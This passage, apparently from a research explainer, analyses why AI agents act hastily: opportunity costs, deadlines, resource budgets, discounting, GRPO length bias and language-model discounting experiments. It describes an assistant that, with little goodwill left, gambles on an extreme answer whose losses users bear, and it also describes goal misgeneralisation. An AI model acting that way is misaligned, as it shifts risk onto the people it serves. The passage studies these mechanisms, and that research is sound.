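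An agent that maximises reward per hour can therefore look as if it discounts the future. Sutlief and colleagues show that if the agent spends a time T between opportunities and earns nothing during it, a reward r that takes a time t to obtain is worth r/(1 + t/T) in immediate reward. This is again a hyperbolic discount function, although the agent has no preference about time. This is one reason an observer cannot easily infer from an agent's choices why it hurries.

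Agents can also misjudge how much reward they give up by taking longer. Sutlief and colleagues report that people and animals are good at deciding whether to accept a single offer, but too often choose a small early reward over a larger later one. The researchers suspect that both give too little weight to the time they spend outside the activity. If a Go player needs 40 minutes to find an opponent, slow play earns 0.24 points an hour and fast play 0.20. A player who ignored the search would play fast, because fast play earns 0.6 points per hour of play and slow play only 0.4, and would lose a sixth of the available points.

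A long horizon can favour slow investments over immediate gains. Suppose a professional offers Go lessons, each of which takes 50 points and a week away from the coffee shop, and turns 1% of the player's losses into wins. Someone who plays fast for forty hours a week gives up 74 points for the first lesson, including the week's lost play, and gains about 0.96 points a week afterwards. They recover the 74 points after about 77 weeks, so a player who will stay in town for ten years should take the lesson, but one who will leave in a year should skip it.

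An AI agent has an opportunity cost only if its objective counts what it could do with the time it saves. If the payments agent's objective covers only this repair, the agent gains nothing by moving on, however many other jobs are waiting. Its operator may still want it to move on, because the operator pays for the computing time and cares about the other jobs.

### Deadlines

With a known deadline at step 100 and no other threat, an undiscounted agent should wait until then to collect the linearly growing reward. An agent that is unsure of the deadline should act sooner. If it knows only that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between now and step 100, the chance that the deadline has not passed by step t is 1 − t/100. The expected reward from collecting at step t is therefore t(1 − t/100), which is highest at step 50. Because the deadline must come by step 100, the hazard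 rate rises as the agent waits, from 1% a step at the beginning to 2% at step 50 and 10% at step 90.

An agent may also know the deadline but not how long the work will take. Suppose the payments agent has 25 minutes left, and the tests and corrections take between 10 and 30 minutes, with every duration equally likely. If the agent starts the tests, it has a 25% chance of running out of time. If it would then have nothing to submit, starting the tests leads to a correct repair about 71% of the time, compared with 80% for submitting at once. But if it can stop the tests in the last minute and submit the original repair, the chance of success is at least 91%. The deadline therefore justifies skipping the tests only if the agent can't fall back on the original repair.

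### Limited budgets

A shortage of resources can change how much risk an agent takes as well as how fast it works. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a survival bandit. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, the agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the process ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon, and its objective includes no preference about risk or time.

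One example in the paper is a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin pays $10 half the time and costs $10 half the time, so its average payoff is zero. But an agent that starts with $1 cannot lose more than $1. With one round to play, its expected gain is $4.50 from the golden coin and $1 from the silver coin. With three rounds, the golden coin is still the better first choice, giving an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 if the agent starts with the silver coin.

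With ten rounds, the agent should start with the silver coin, because it has more to lose when more rounds are left. Ten silver coins would bring its budget to $11 for certain. One golden coin followed by nine silver ones would bring it to $20 half the time and leave nothing otherwise, an average of $10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results:

- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the option with the highest average reward.
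- With a small budget and a long horizon, it becomes cautious and may accept lower rewards to stay in the game.
- With a small budget and a short horizon, it takes risks, because it will not have to bear the full cost of a bad outcome.

Limited resources can make an agent more careful or more reckless. An agent near the end of its budget might gamble by skipping the tests if a failed repair would be no worse for it than running out of steps. An agent with an equally small budget but a long future would have more reason to protect what it has.

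The risk-taking can harm whoever the agent works for, because that person may bear the losses that the agent escapes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues imagine an assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A moderate answer earns 10 points of goodwill 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer earns 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. With one round left and 10 points of goodwill, the assistant can lose only 10 points either way. That limit raises the average gain to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

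A larger penalty for the disaster would not help, because the assistant already loses everything it has. The designers would have to raise the reward for a safer option, such as asking the user for more detail. They could also make the assistant plan further ahead, since the extreme answer becomes less attractive when the assistant has many rounds to lose.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin problem to five language models. All five chose the silver coin when there were ten rounds. With three rounds and plenty of room to think, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) correctly chose the golden coin. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver, as did the reasoning models when the prompt told them to think as little as possible. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and much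 stronger models have since replaced all five. Still, it shows that an agent may need to reason well to respond to the incentive at all. The theory assumes that the agent knows every probability, plans perfectly and manages a single resource.

Scarcity can also make an agent look impatient. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's models, an agent must consume a minimum amount to survive. As its consumption approaches that minimum, it can hardly save anything, however good the return. A standard measurement would give a very high discount rate, although the agent's actual rate has not changed.

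### Perishable and uncertain rewards

Some rewards shrink while the agent waits, so their growth rate in the waiting rule is negative. Even an agent with a discount rate of zero should collect them immediately. Tannira and Bettencourt use this to explain why people should appear to discount food more steeply than money. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so a person who cares equally about today and next week would still take the food today.

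The value of a repair can shrink in the same way. Suppose the original fault in the payments program makes 50 payments fail every hour. Testing takes an hour and lowers the chance of a faulty repair from 20% to 5%. A faulty repair would cause 1,000 failed payments before anyone reversed it, so testing prevents 150 failures on average, while the delay causes 50. The agent should run the tests. If the original fault were causing 200 failures an hour, the agent should submit the repair at once. The agent is only minimising the number of failed payments in both cases.

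Uncertainty about a reward's growth can also make waiting less attractive, if the agent dislikes risk. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows at an average rate g but fluctuates along the way. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the agent would accept in its place, grows at the rate

g − ησ²/2

where σ measures the size of the fluctuations and η measures the agent's aversion to risk. If a reward grows by 5% a year on average and σ is 20%, an agent with η = 0 sees growth of 5%, and one with η = 1 sees 3%. An agent with η = 3 sees the reward shrink by 1% a year and collects it immediately, even though it faces no hazard and does not discount. Its haste comes from a preference about risk.

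### Competitors

A rival that might take the reward first acts as a hazard. If the reward grows linearly and one rival has a 5% chance of taking it at each step, the agent should collect at step 20. With five such rivals acting independently, the hazard rate is about 0.25 and the best time to collect is step 4.

Rivals may respond to an agent's plans rather than act by chance, and this can make them all hurry even if none of them is impatient. Suppose that a prize grows by 1 a step until it reaches 20 at step 20, and that two agents split it if they claim it at the same time. If both wait until step 20, each gets 10. But either could get 19 by claiming the prize alone at step 19. Knowing this, the other would claim it at step 18, and the same reasoning continues almost to the beginning. Both would do better if they could enforce an agreement to wait.

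Competition also matters if the agent's reward is its share of a growing total. Tannira and Bettencourt explain that in evolution, later offspring count for less when the population is growing, because each one is a smaller share of it. If a population grows by 2% a year, an offspring born 35 years from now will be half as large a share as one born now. The discount rate on reproduction is the population's growth rate plus the risk of death, so a lineage that never died would still gain by reproducing early.

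### Securing resources and waiting to use them

Delay loses the most when an agent's goal covers the whole accessible universe. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives delay would lose for a civilisation that wants to create as many worthwhile lives as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and its neighbours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ per second. Each century of delay in colonising the supercluster would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or around 10²⁹ a second. If we count only biological humans, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would still exceed 10¹³ lives a second.

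The calculation gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Delay is a loss because the stars keep burning fuel that the civilisation could have used.

Yet Bostrom concludes that such a civilisation should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up at most about 1% of the time available. Lowering the risk of never colonising by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a civilisation should save a year only if doing so adds less than about one in a billion to the risk of failure.

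The answer changes if the goal is to benefit people who already exist. They may die before the benefits arrive, which gives the civilisation a reason to develop technology faster and accept some additional risk. Bostrom argues that someone with this goal would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age. Human mortality is the hazard that creates urgency here, again without any discounting of the future.

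Once a civilisation controls its resources, it may have a reason to leave them unused. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after dormancy through a hot season, is that the aliens are waiting for the universe to cool.

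The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so a joule can erase twice as many bits if the temperature halves. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković estimate that a civilisation could perform about 10³⁰ times as much computation by waiting until the far future, when the universe will be colder. A maximiser that accepted this estimate and did not discount the future would save its energy for an extremely long time.

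It would still hurry to acquire that energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that early civilisations have a much better chance of colonising space and pre-empting later ones. Stars that nobody controls also keep burning, using up energy the agent could have saved. The same goal therefore gives it reason to secure resources quickly and then wait to use them.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for waiting. When a computer erases a bit, it has to move disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. The aestivation argument depends on the assumption that this entropy must go into the radiation that fills space, which takes less energy when the radiation is cold. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel point out that the universe contains vast amounts of matter that has not reached its maximum entropy. A civilisation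 could transfer the entropy to that matter instead, using up one bit of the matter's remaining capacity for each bit erased. This ratio does not depend on the temperature of space, so waiting does not improve it.

If they are right, the civilisation's stored resources do not become more useful as the universe cools. By the waiting rule, even a small chance of losing them would then justify using them sooner, and the civilisation would still have reason to acquire them early. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation devoted to computing could do most of its work close to home while sending cheap probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars.

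## How training puts a cost on time, by design or by accident

Training can make an agent hurry, as can hazards, rivals and deadlines. Developers sometimes penalize extra time on purpose because they want shorter routes or answers. They can also do so by accident, when a setting they chose for another reason changes how long the agent works.

### Deliberate costs of time

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes to a goal. The short route takes 5 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, and the long route takes 15 steps and always succeeds. The agent gets one attempt, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. If only success counts, the short route has an expected reward of 8 and the long route has an expected reward of 10, so the long route is better.

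A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward for every step. The short route is then worth 8 − 5c and the long route 10 − 15c. The two are equal at c = 0.2, and the short route is worth more when c is higher.

A discount factor has a similar effect. The reward on the fifth step is weighted by γ⁴ and the reward on the fifteenth by γ¹⁴, so the routes are equally good when 8γ⁴ = 10γ¹⁴. This gives γ¹⁰ = 0.8, so γ is about 0.978. Below that value, the short route is better.

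| Training objective | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 8 | 10 | Long |
| Penalty of 0.1 per step | 7.5 | 8.5 | Long |
| Penalty of 0.3 per step | 6.5 | 5.5 | Short |
| γ = 0.99 | 7.69 | 8.69 | Long |
| γ = 0.97 | 7.08 | 6.53 | Short |
| Time limit of 12 steps | 8 | 0 | Short |

At the two thresholds, each step carries nearly the same penalty. At γ = 0.978, each step of delay reduces a reward of between 8 and 10 by about 2.2%, or about 0.2.

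Changing the reward for success affects the two methods differently. If the reward were 20, the long route would remain better up to a penalty of 0.4 per step, but the threshold for γ would not change, because discounting reduces the reward by a percentage. With a penalty above 1.6 per step, even the short route's total penalty exceeds its average reward, so an agent that could quit at the start should do so. Discounting shrinks the reward but never makes it negative, so an attempt is still worth more than nothing.

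A time limit ends the episode after a fixed number of steps. A limit of 12 prevents the agent from ever finishing the long route, while a limit of 15 or more has no effect on its choice. Developers often set a limit only to keep training affordable. If the learning algorithm then treats a run that reached the limit as one that earned nothing, the agent learns to avoid long routes and may keep avoiding them after training, when there is no limit. The algorithm can prevent this by adding an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected after the limit.

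Developers of language models usually penalise tokens. If each step of the example stood for 100 tokens, the routes would be answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a penalty above 0.0002 per token would give the short answer the higher expected reward, despite its lower accuracy.

Such penalties don't always reduce accuracy. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* added three length-aware rewards to the ordinary training of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In four settings, the models' responses became much shorter and their performance stayed the same or improved. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses a discount for the same purpose and interprets it as a small penalty on each token. A model that drops only useless tokens is not hasty, because its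 answers are just as good.

The timing of the penalty may matter. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains for accuracy first and adds pressure for brevity in a second stage. One reason for this order is that an early penalty might teach a model to give up quickly, because a model that can't yet solve a problem is penalized less for a short wrong answer than for a long one.

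### The dispute over the discount factor

Economists and reinforcement learning researchers use the same discount factor, γ, but disagree about what it is. As Rawat explains, economists treat it as part of a person's preferences. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans derived it from the assumptions that people prefer earlier rewards to later ones and that their preferences depend on the length of a delay, not on the calendar date. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (2023) applies this reading to learning agents, describing the discount factor as the size of the agent's time preference.

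On the other reading, γ is there to make the mathematics work. Many learning algorithms repeatedly update their estimates of how much reward will follow from each state. With γ = 0.9, each exact update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most 90% of its previous size, so the estimates converge on a single answer. With γ = 1, this guarantee disappears. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) adds that discounting reduces the errors and random variation that come from distant rewards, and that training can become unstable and slow as γ approaches 1.

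They nevertheless object to treating γ as a mere setting, because it changes what the agent learns to do. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets. The nearest gives a reward of 40 or nothing, with equal probability, at step 1. The next gives 70 or nothing, with the same odds, at step 3. With γ = 0.8, the nearest target is worth 16 and the next is worth 17.92, the most of any target. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), they are worth 10 and 8.75, and the nearest target is best.

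Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a rational agent needs a fixed discount factor γ. He imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up. Nothing about these values seems irrational, but no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce both these values and the ones Pitis gives to plans that include a jump. At γ = 0.9, a model that values the best plans correctly gives −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle one, which reverses their order.

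Pitis then derives a more general rule from seven axioms of rational choice. The discount can vary with the agent's state and action, and it can exceed 1 on some steps, as long as the weight on future rewards eventually shrinks toward zero. A fixed γ is therefore a special case of this rule, not a requirement of rationality.

He also proves that a designer can choose any γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1 and find rewards that make the same policy optimal. In the two-route example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward only for success, the short route is worth 5.25 and the long route 2.29. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 10 for success and adds a reward of 1 for each of the first fourteen steps of the long route and 0.8 for each of the first four steps of the short route. The discounted totals are then exactly 10 for the long route and 8 for the short one, which were their original values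 without discounting. The designer had to know the value of each route to set these rewards, so the theorem is not a practical recipe, but it does mean that one cannot tell from γ alone how patient an agent's best policy is.

If the rewards stay the same, the developers' reason for choosing γ doesn't affect the best policy. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 makes the short route better, whether the engineer did it to stabilize training or to make the agent hurry.

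### Rewards for progress

An agent rewarded only at the goal may take a long time to find it, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can accidentally change how long the agent should take to reach the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives the agent an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

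F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. If every ending has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent receives this amount whatever it does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the example with γ = 1, let the potential be −0.3 times the number of steps left to the goal. It is −1.5 at the start, where the goal is five steps away. An agent on the short route gains 0.3 on each step, for a total of 1.5. An agent on the long route loses 2.7 on its first step, which leaves it fourteen steps from the goal, and then gains 0.3 on each remaining step, so its total is also 1.5. The routes are now worth 9.5 and 11.5, so the long route is still better by 2.

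The penalty for moving away from the goal is essential. If the designer rewarded progress without this penalty, the agent could step back and forth and collect 0.3 each time it returned. The theorem doesn't cover a step penalty either, because the total depends on how many steps the agent takes. The theorem also applies only to the best policy. Training may stop at a worse one, and shaping can affect which one.

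### How a loss can favour short or long answers

A language model can learn to write shorter or longer answers even if γ is 1 and the reward ignores length. The cause is a division in the loss. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker gives each a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
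2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than average.
3. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
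4. The algorithm divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose that the model writes two correct answers and two wrong ones, and that each pair has one answer of 500 tokens and one of 1,500. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token after the division |
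|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | 0.0020 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −1 | −0.0007 |

The checker gives both correct answers the same score, but training reinforces each token of the short one three times as strongly as each token of the long one. Training also penalizes each token of the short wrong answer three times as strongly as each token of the long wrong answer. Over many updates, correct answers tend to become shorter and wrong answers longer.

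Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argued that the division by length could explain part of the growth. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, so tokens with the same advantage get the same weight. It also omits the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

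They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with each version. Answers grew longer under both as the rewards rose, but after the rewards levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept growing. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter on five benchmarks. The growth that remained after the correction may reflect useful reasoning.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations they examined of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), although PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers accidentally changed how much models write by carrying the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every passage has the same length.

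#### A second derivation

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, predict the same pattern but dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that the sum for a longer answer includes more tokens, as well as being divided by a larger number. In GRPO, these effects cancel at the start of an update, so the average over the tokens equals the advantage whatever the answer's length.

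This is correct, but it doesn't remove the bias. In the example, at the first token where the short and long answers differ, the division still gives the short answer's token three times the weight of the long answer's. Fatemi and colleagues' own theorem about two correct answers of different lengths contains the same ratio of lengths.

They also consider the token that ends an answer. If a wrong answer has a negative advantage, training makes this token less likely, so the model tends to continue. This is only part of the effect, because the same update also makes the answer's other tokens less likely, which slightly raises the chance of stopping at those earlier points.

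Their analysis of PPO adds another setting, λ. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward as the answer unfolds. λ controls how strongly a surprise at the end affects the tokens before it. If the critic's prediction hardly changes along the way and the final reward differs from it by R, a token k places before the end receives an advantage of about λᵏR. The average over an answer of T tokens is

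(R/T)(1 + λ + λ² + …) ≈ R/(T(1 − λ))

The loss is proportional to the negative of this average. With γ = 1 and the common setting λ = 0.95, it is about −20R/T. For a wrong answer with R = −1, the loss is 0.04 at 500 tokens and 0.013 at 1,500, so the longer answer has the lower loss. For a correct answer with R = 1, the losses are −0.04 and −0.013, so the shorter answer has the lower loss.

At λ = 1, the average is roughly R at any length, but the critic's errors add up over the whole answer, and Fatemi and colleagues found that training became slower or unstable. The T in the formula comes from averaging over the tokens, which Liu and colleagues call a mistake. Without that averaging, the total would be about R/(1 − λ) regardless of length, so the two papers agree more than they appear to.

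To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer. This fits the derivation but does not prove that the loss caused the growth. Each update changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the model has already written, and does not directly set a length.

#### Which direction the bias takes

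The effect of the bias depends on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that training on hard problems lengthens a model's answers because the model gets more of those problems wrong. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers, which suggests that the incorrect answers caused much of the growth in length.

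*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the bias can also make answers shorter. According to the paper, the bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the old and new models' probabilities for whole answers instead of single tokens, correct answers dominate the updates and the model's answers become steadily shorter. An agent trained this way on tasks it mostly solves could learn to stop early even though nobody penalised length.

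Other measured differences are small or hard to interpret. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics questions averaged 295 tokens for a model trained with GRPO and 281 for the base model, while correct answers averaged about 212 for both. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones under GRPO. But hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so a difference in length is weak evidence of bias. One of the models Fatemi and colleagues examined averaged 3,204 tokens for correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and 10,436 for wrong ones.

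A penalty for changing too much during training can also discourage long answers. Developers often compare the model with a copy from before training and reduce its reward according to how much their predictions differ at each token. The expected penalty per token is never negative, so it adds up over a long answer. At an average of 0.0001 per token, a 500-token answer would lose 0.05 and a 5,000-token answer would lose 0.5, half the reward for being correct. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) offset this with a bonus for length, which consistently led to longer and more detailed reasoning. Without the bonus, the training worked in some settings but not in others.

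All of these time penalties are part of the training objective, even though nobody intended them. A developer who checks only the reward and the discount factor could miss them and wrongly conclude that an agent's haste came from somewhere else.

### Whether a trained system inherits its training horizon

The discount factor γ affects a trained agent only through the parameters that training produced, so the agent's effective horizon can be longer or shorter than the one its developers set.

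Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give an early example of a longer time horizon. They tested whether learners with γ = 0, which should optimize only for the immediate reward, would act for the sake of later rewards. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its past self. Cooperating gives the agent a smaller reward in the current round than defecting would, but benefits it in the next.

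As an invented example, suppose the agent receives 3 for having cooperated in the previous round and 1 for defecting in the current one. Defecting always adds 1 to the present reward, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect, which earns 1 per round, while always cooperating would earn 3.

Ordinary learning algorithms defected, as intended. But some learners cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This happens after many rounds, when a learner that cooperated earlier may be earning more, so the process can favour cooperation even though each learner's own updates don't account for the future.

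Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed the test in some cases. A learner can fail without looking ahead, by crediting its present action with a reward that its previous action earned. With the payoffs above, an agent that keeps defecting learns that defection yields a reward of 1. It then switches back to cooperating if its estimate for cooperation is still 3 from an earlier period.

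Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment so that a learner would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated content recommender, where population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The experiments show that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. However, they used small learners that kept learning as they acted, so they provide little evidence about how often language models with fixed parameters develop longer horizons. Still, developers select in a similar way when they compare several versions of an agent after long runs and keep the best one.

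#### Goals that fit the training but not the task

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. The agent behaves correctly in training, so the developers see no sign of the difference. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with a video game in which the agent had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

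A preference about time could arise in the same way. Suppose developers train an agent with no penalty for taking longer, on pairs of routes where the shorter one also happens to be safer. An agent that learned to choose the safer route would earn the same rewards as one that learned to choose the shorter route. The two would choose differently only on a pair like the one above, where the long route is safer. An agent that took the short route there would have an emergent time preference, since its objective placed no value on speed.

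An agent can also be trained with a heavy penalty for each step and still not learn a general preference for finishing sooner. If it trains on a single map, it might learn to turn left at the first corner because the short route starts there. On another map, it might turn left into a long detour.

#### Haste copied from people

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text and doesn't reward it for finishing tasks, but the model can still learn haste from what people write. Programmers postpone tests because a release is due, and students skip steps because an exam is about to end. The model might do the same even when there is no deadline.

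There is some evidence that models pick up habits of this kind before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base model already produced remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" and sometimes started again or checked its work. A model can therefore learn human ways of talking about effort from text, but researchers have to measure its choices to tell whether it prefers to finish sooner.

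Later training can strengthen or weaken a habit of hurrying that a model copied from its pretraining text. If hurried answers happen to score well, reinforcement learning will make them more common. If length doesn't affect the score, training may not change the habit. Retraining the same pretrained model without a step penalty would not remove haste that came from the text, so retraining can help show whether the text or the penalty caused it.

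## What language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Economists ask people to make intertemporal choices, such as between $50 today and $80 in a month. Researchers can give language models the same choices to test whether they have an emergent time preference. The results so far conflict. One small model looked five times as patient as people on one test and less patient than people on another.

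### From choices to a discount curve

In the standard test, the respondent chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The researcher raises the later sum until the respondent switches to it. The respondent values the two options equally at that amount, which is called the indifference point. Someone who is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in 12 months gives a reward 12 months away a weight of 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. The weights for several delays form a discount curve.

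A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so it may not switch cleanly between the sooner and later sums. In that case, researchers fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the share of answers that favour the later sum. The indifference point is where the curve crosses 50%.

They can then check whether the exponential formula, γᴰ for a delay of D months, or the hyperbolic one, 1/(1 + kD), describes the weights better. A higher k means steeper discounting. If S is the sooner sum and L the later sum at the indifference point, then

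k = (L/S − 1)/D

In the example, k is 0.042 per month. Either formula can fit a single indifference point, but their predictions differ at longer delays. At 60 months, the hyperbolic formula predicts indifference at $3,500 and the exponential one at about $7,600.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Larger models' answers tended to fit a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. This trend covers only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the rest.

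Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value. A hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays, but its shape alone doesn't show how patient a model is. With k = 1 per month, a reward five years away would keep less than 2% of its value. People's choices tend to be hyperbolic, so a model could have learned the pattern from human text. It could also produce the same curve if it doubted that the later payment would arrive and was unsure how large the risk was.

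### How patient the models appear

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated k itself. They gave four models a questionnaire of 27 choices that Kris Kirby and colleagues used in 1999 to compare heroin patients with people who did not use drugs. Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters), also answered in the role of a heroin patient.

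| Respondent | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 days |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarise the models' discount rates as three to eight times lower than those of the human controls. The threefold difference comes from Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin patient. Without the role, the models' rates were five to eight times lower.

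These rates are still high by financial standards. At k = 0.0016, a respondent would want about $158 in a year instead of $100 today, and at the human controls' rate, about $575. Someone who can borrow and lend at ordinary interest rates should accept much less than either. The models' answers are therefore closer than people's to standard financial advice, which a model could have learned without having any preference about time.

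A second method gave a very different result. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the model switched, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B switched in 26 questions, with a highest k of 0.657 and a median of 0.018, which was about seven times its questionnaire estimate and higher than the human controls' rate. Qwen3-8B switched in only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

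If Qwen3-4B had a stable rate, both methods should have given roughly the same number. They didn't, so the questionnaire did not measure a stable rate. The human figures come from the questionnaire, so the second method does not show that people are more patient than these models.

### Delays, deadlines and the order of the options

A respondent who discounts the future should want more compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this by varying the delay d and the premium r, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. They modelled the probability of choosing the later sum as

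P = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where σ is the logistic function. Normally b₁ is negative, because delay makes the later option less attractive, and b₂ is positive. Along the line where P is 50%, the premium then rises with the delay.

Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for a longer delay, the reverse of the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern but discounted only weakly over short delays. Both models reasoned before answering. Qwen3-4B's failure probably doesn't come from a general inability to compare payoffs, because Tak and colleagues found that it chose between gambles and guaranteed sums almost exactly according to their average payoff.

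Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models take a deadline into account. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum in 10 years. Each model received 960 prompts, which combined:

- ten time horizons, from one month to 50 years, including one condition with no stated horizon
- three later sums: $100,000, $300,000 and $500,000
- eight descriptions of the situation
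- two styles of label for the options
- both orders of the options

Each prompt with a time horizon included an instruction to pick the option with the greatest benefit within that time. At horizons of 1, 2 and 5 years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so a model that follows the instruction should never choose the later sum. The table shows how often four of the models chose it.

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
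|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
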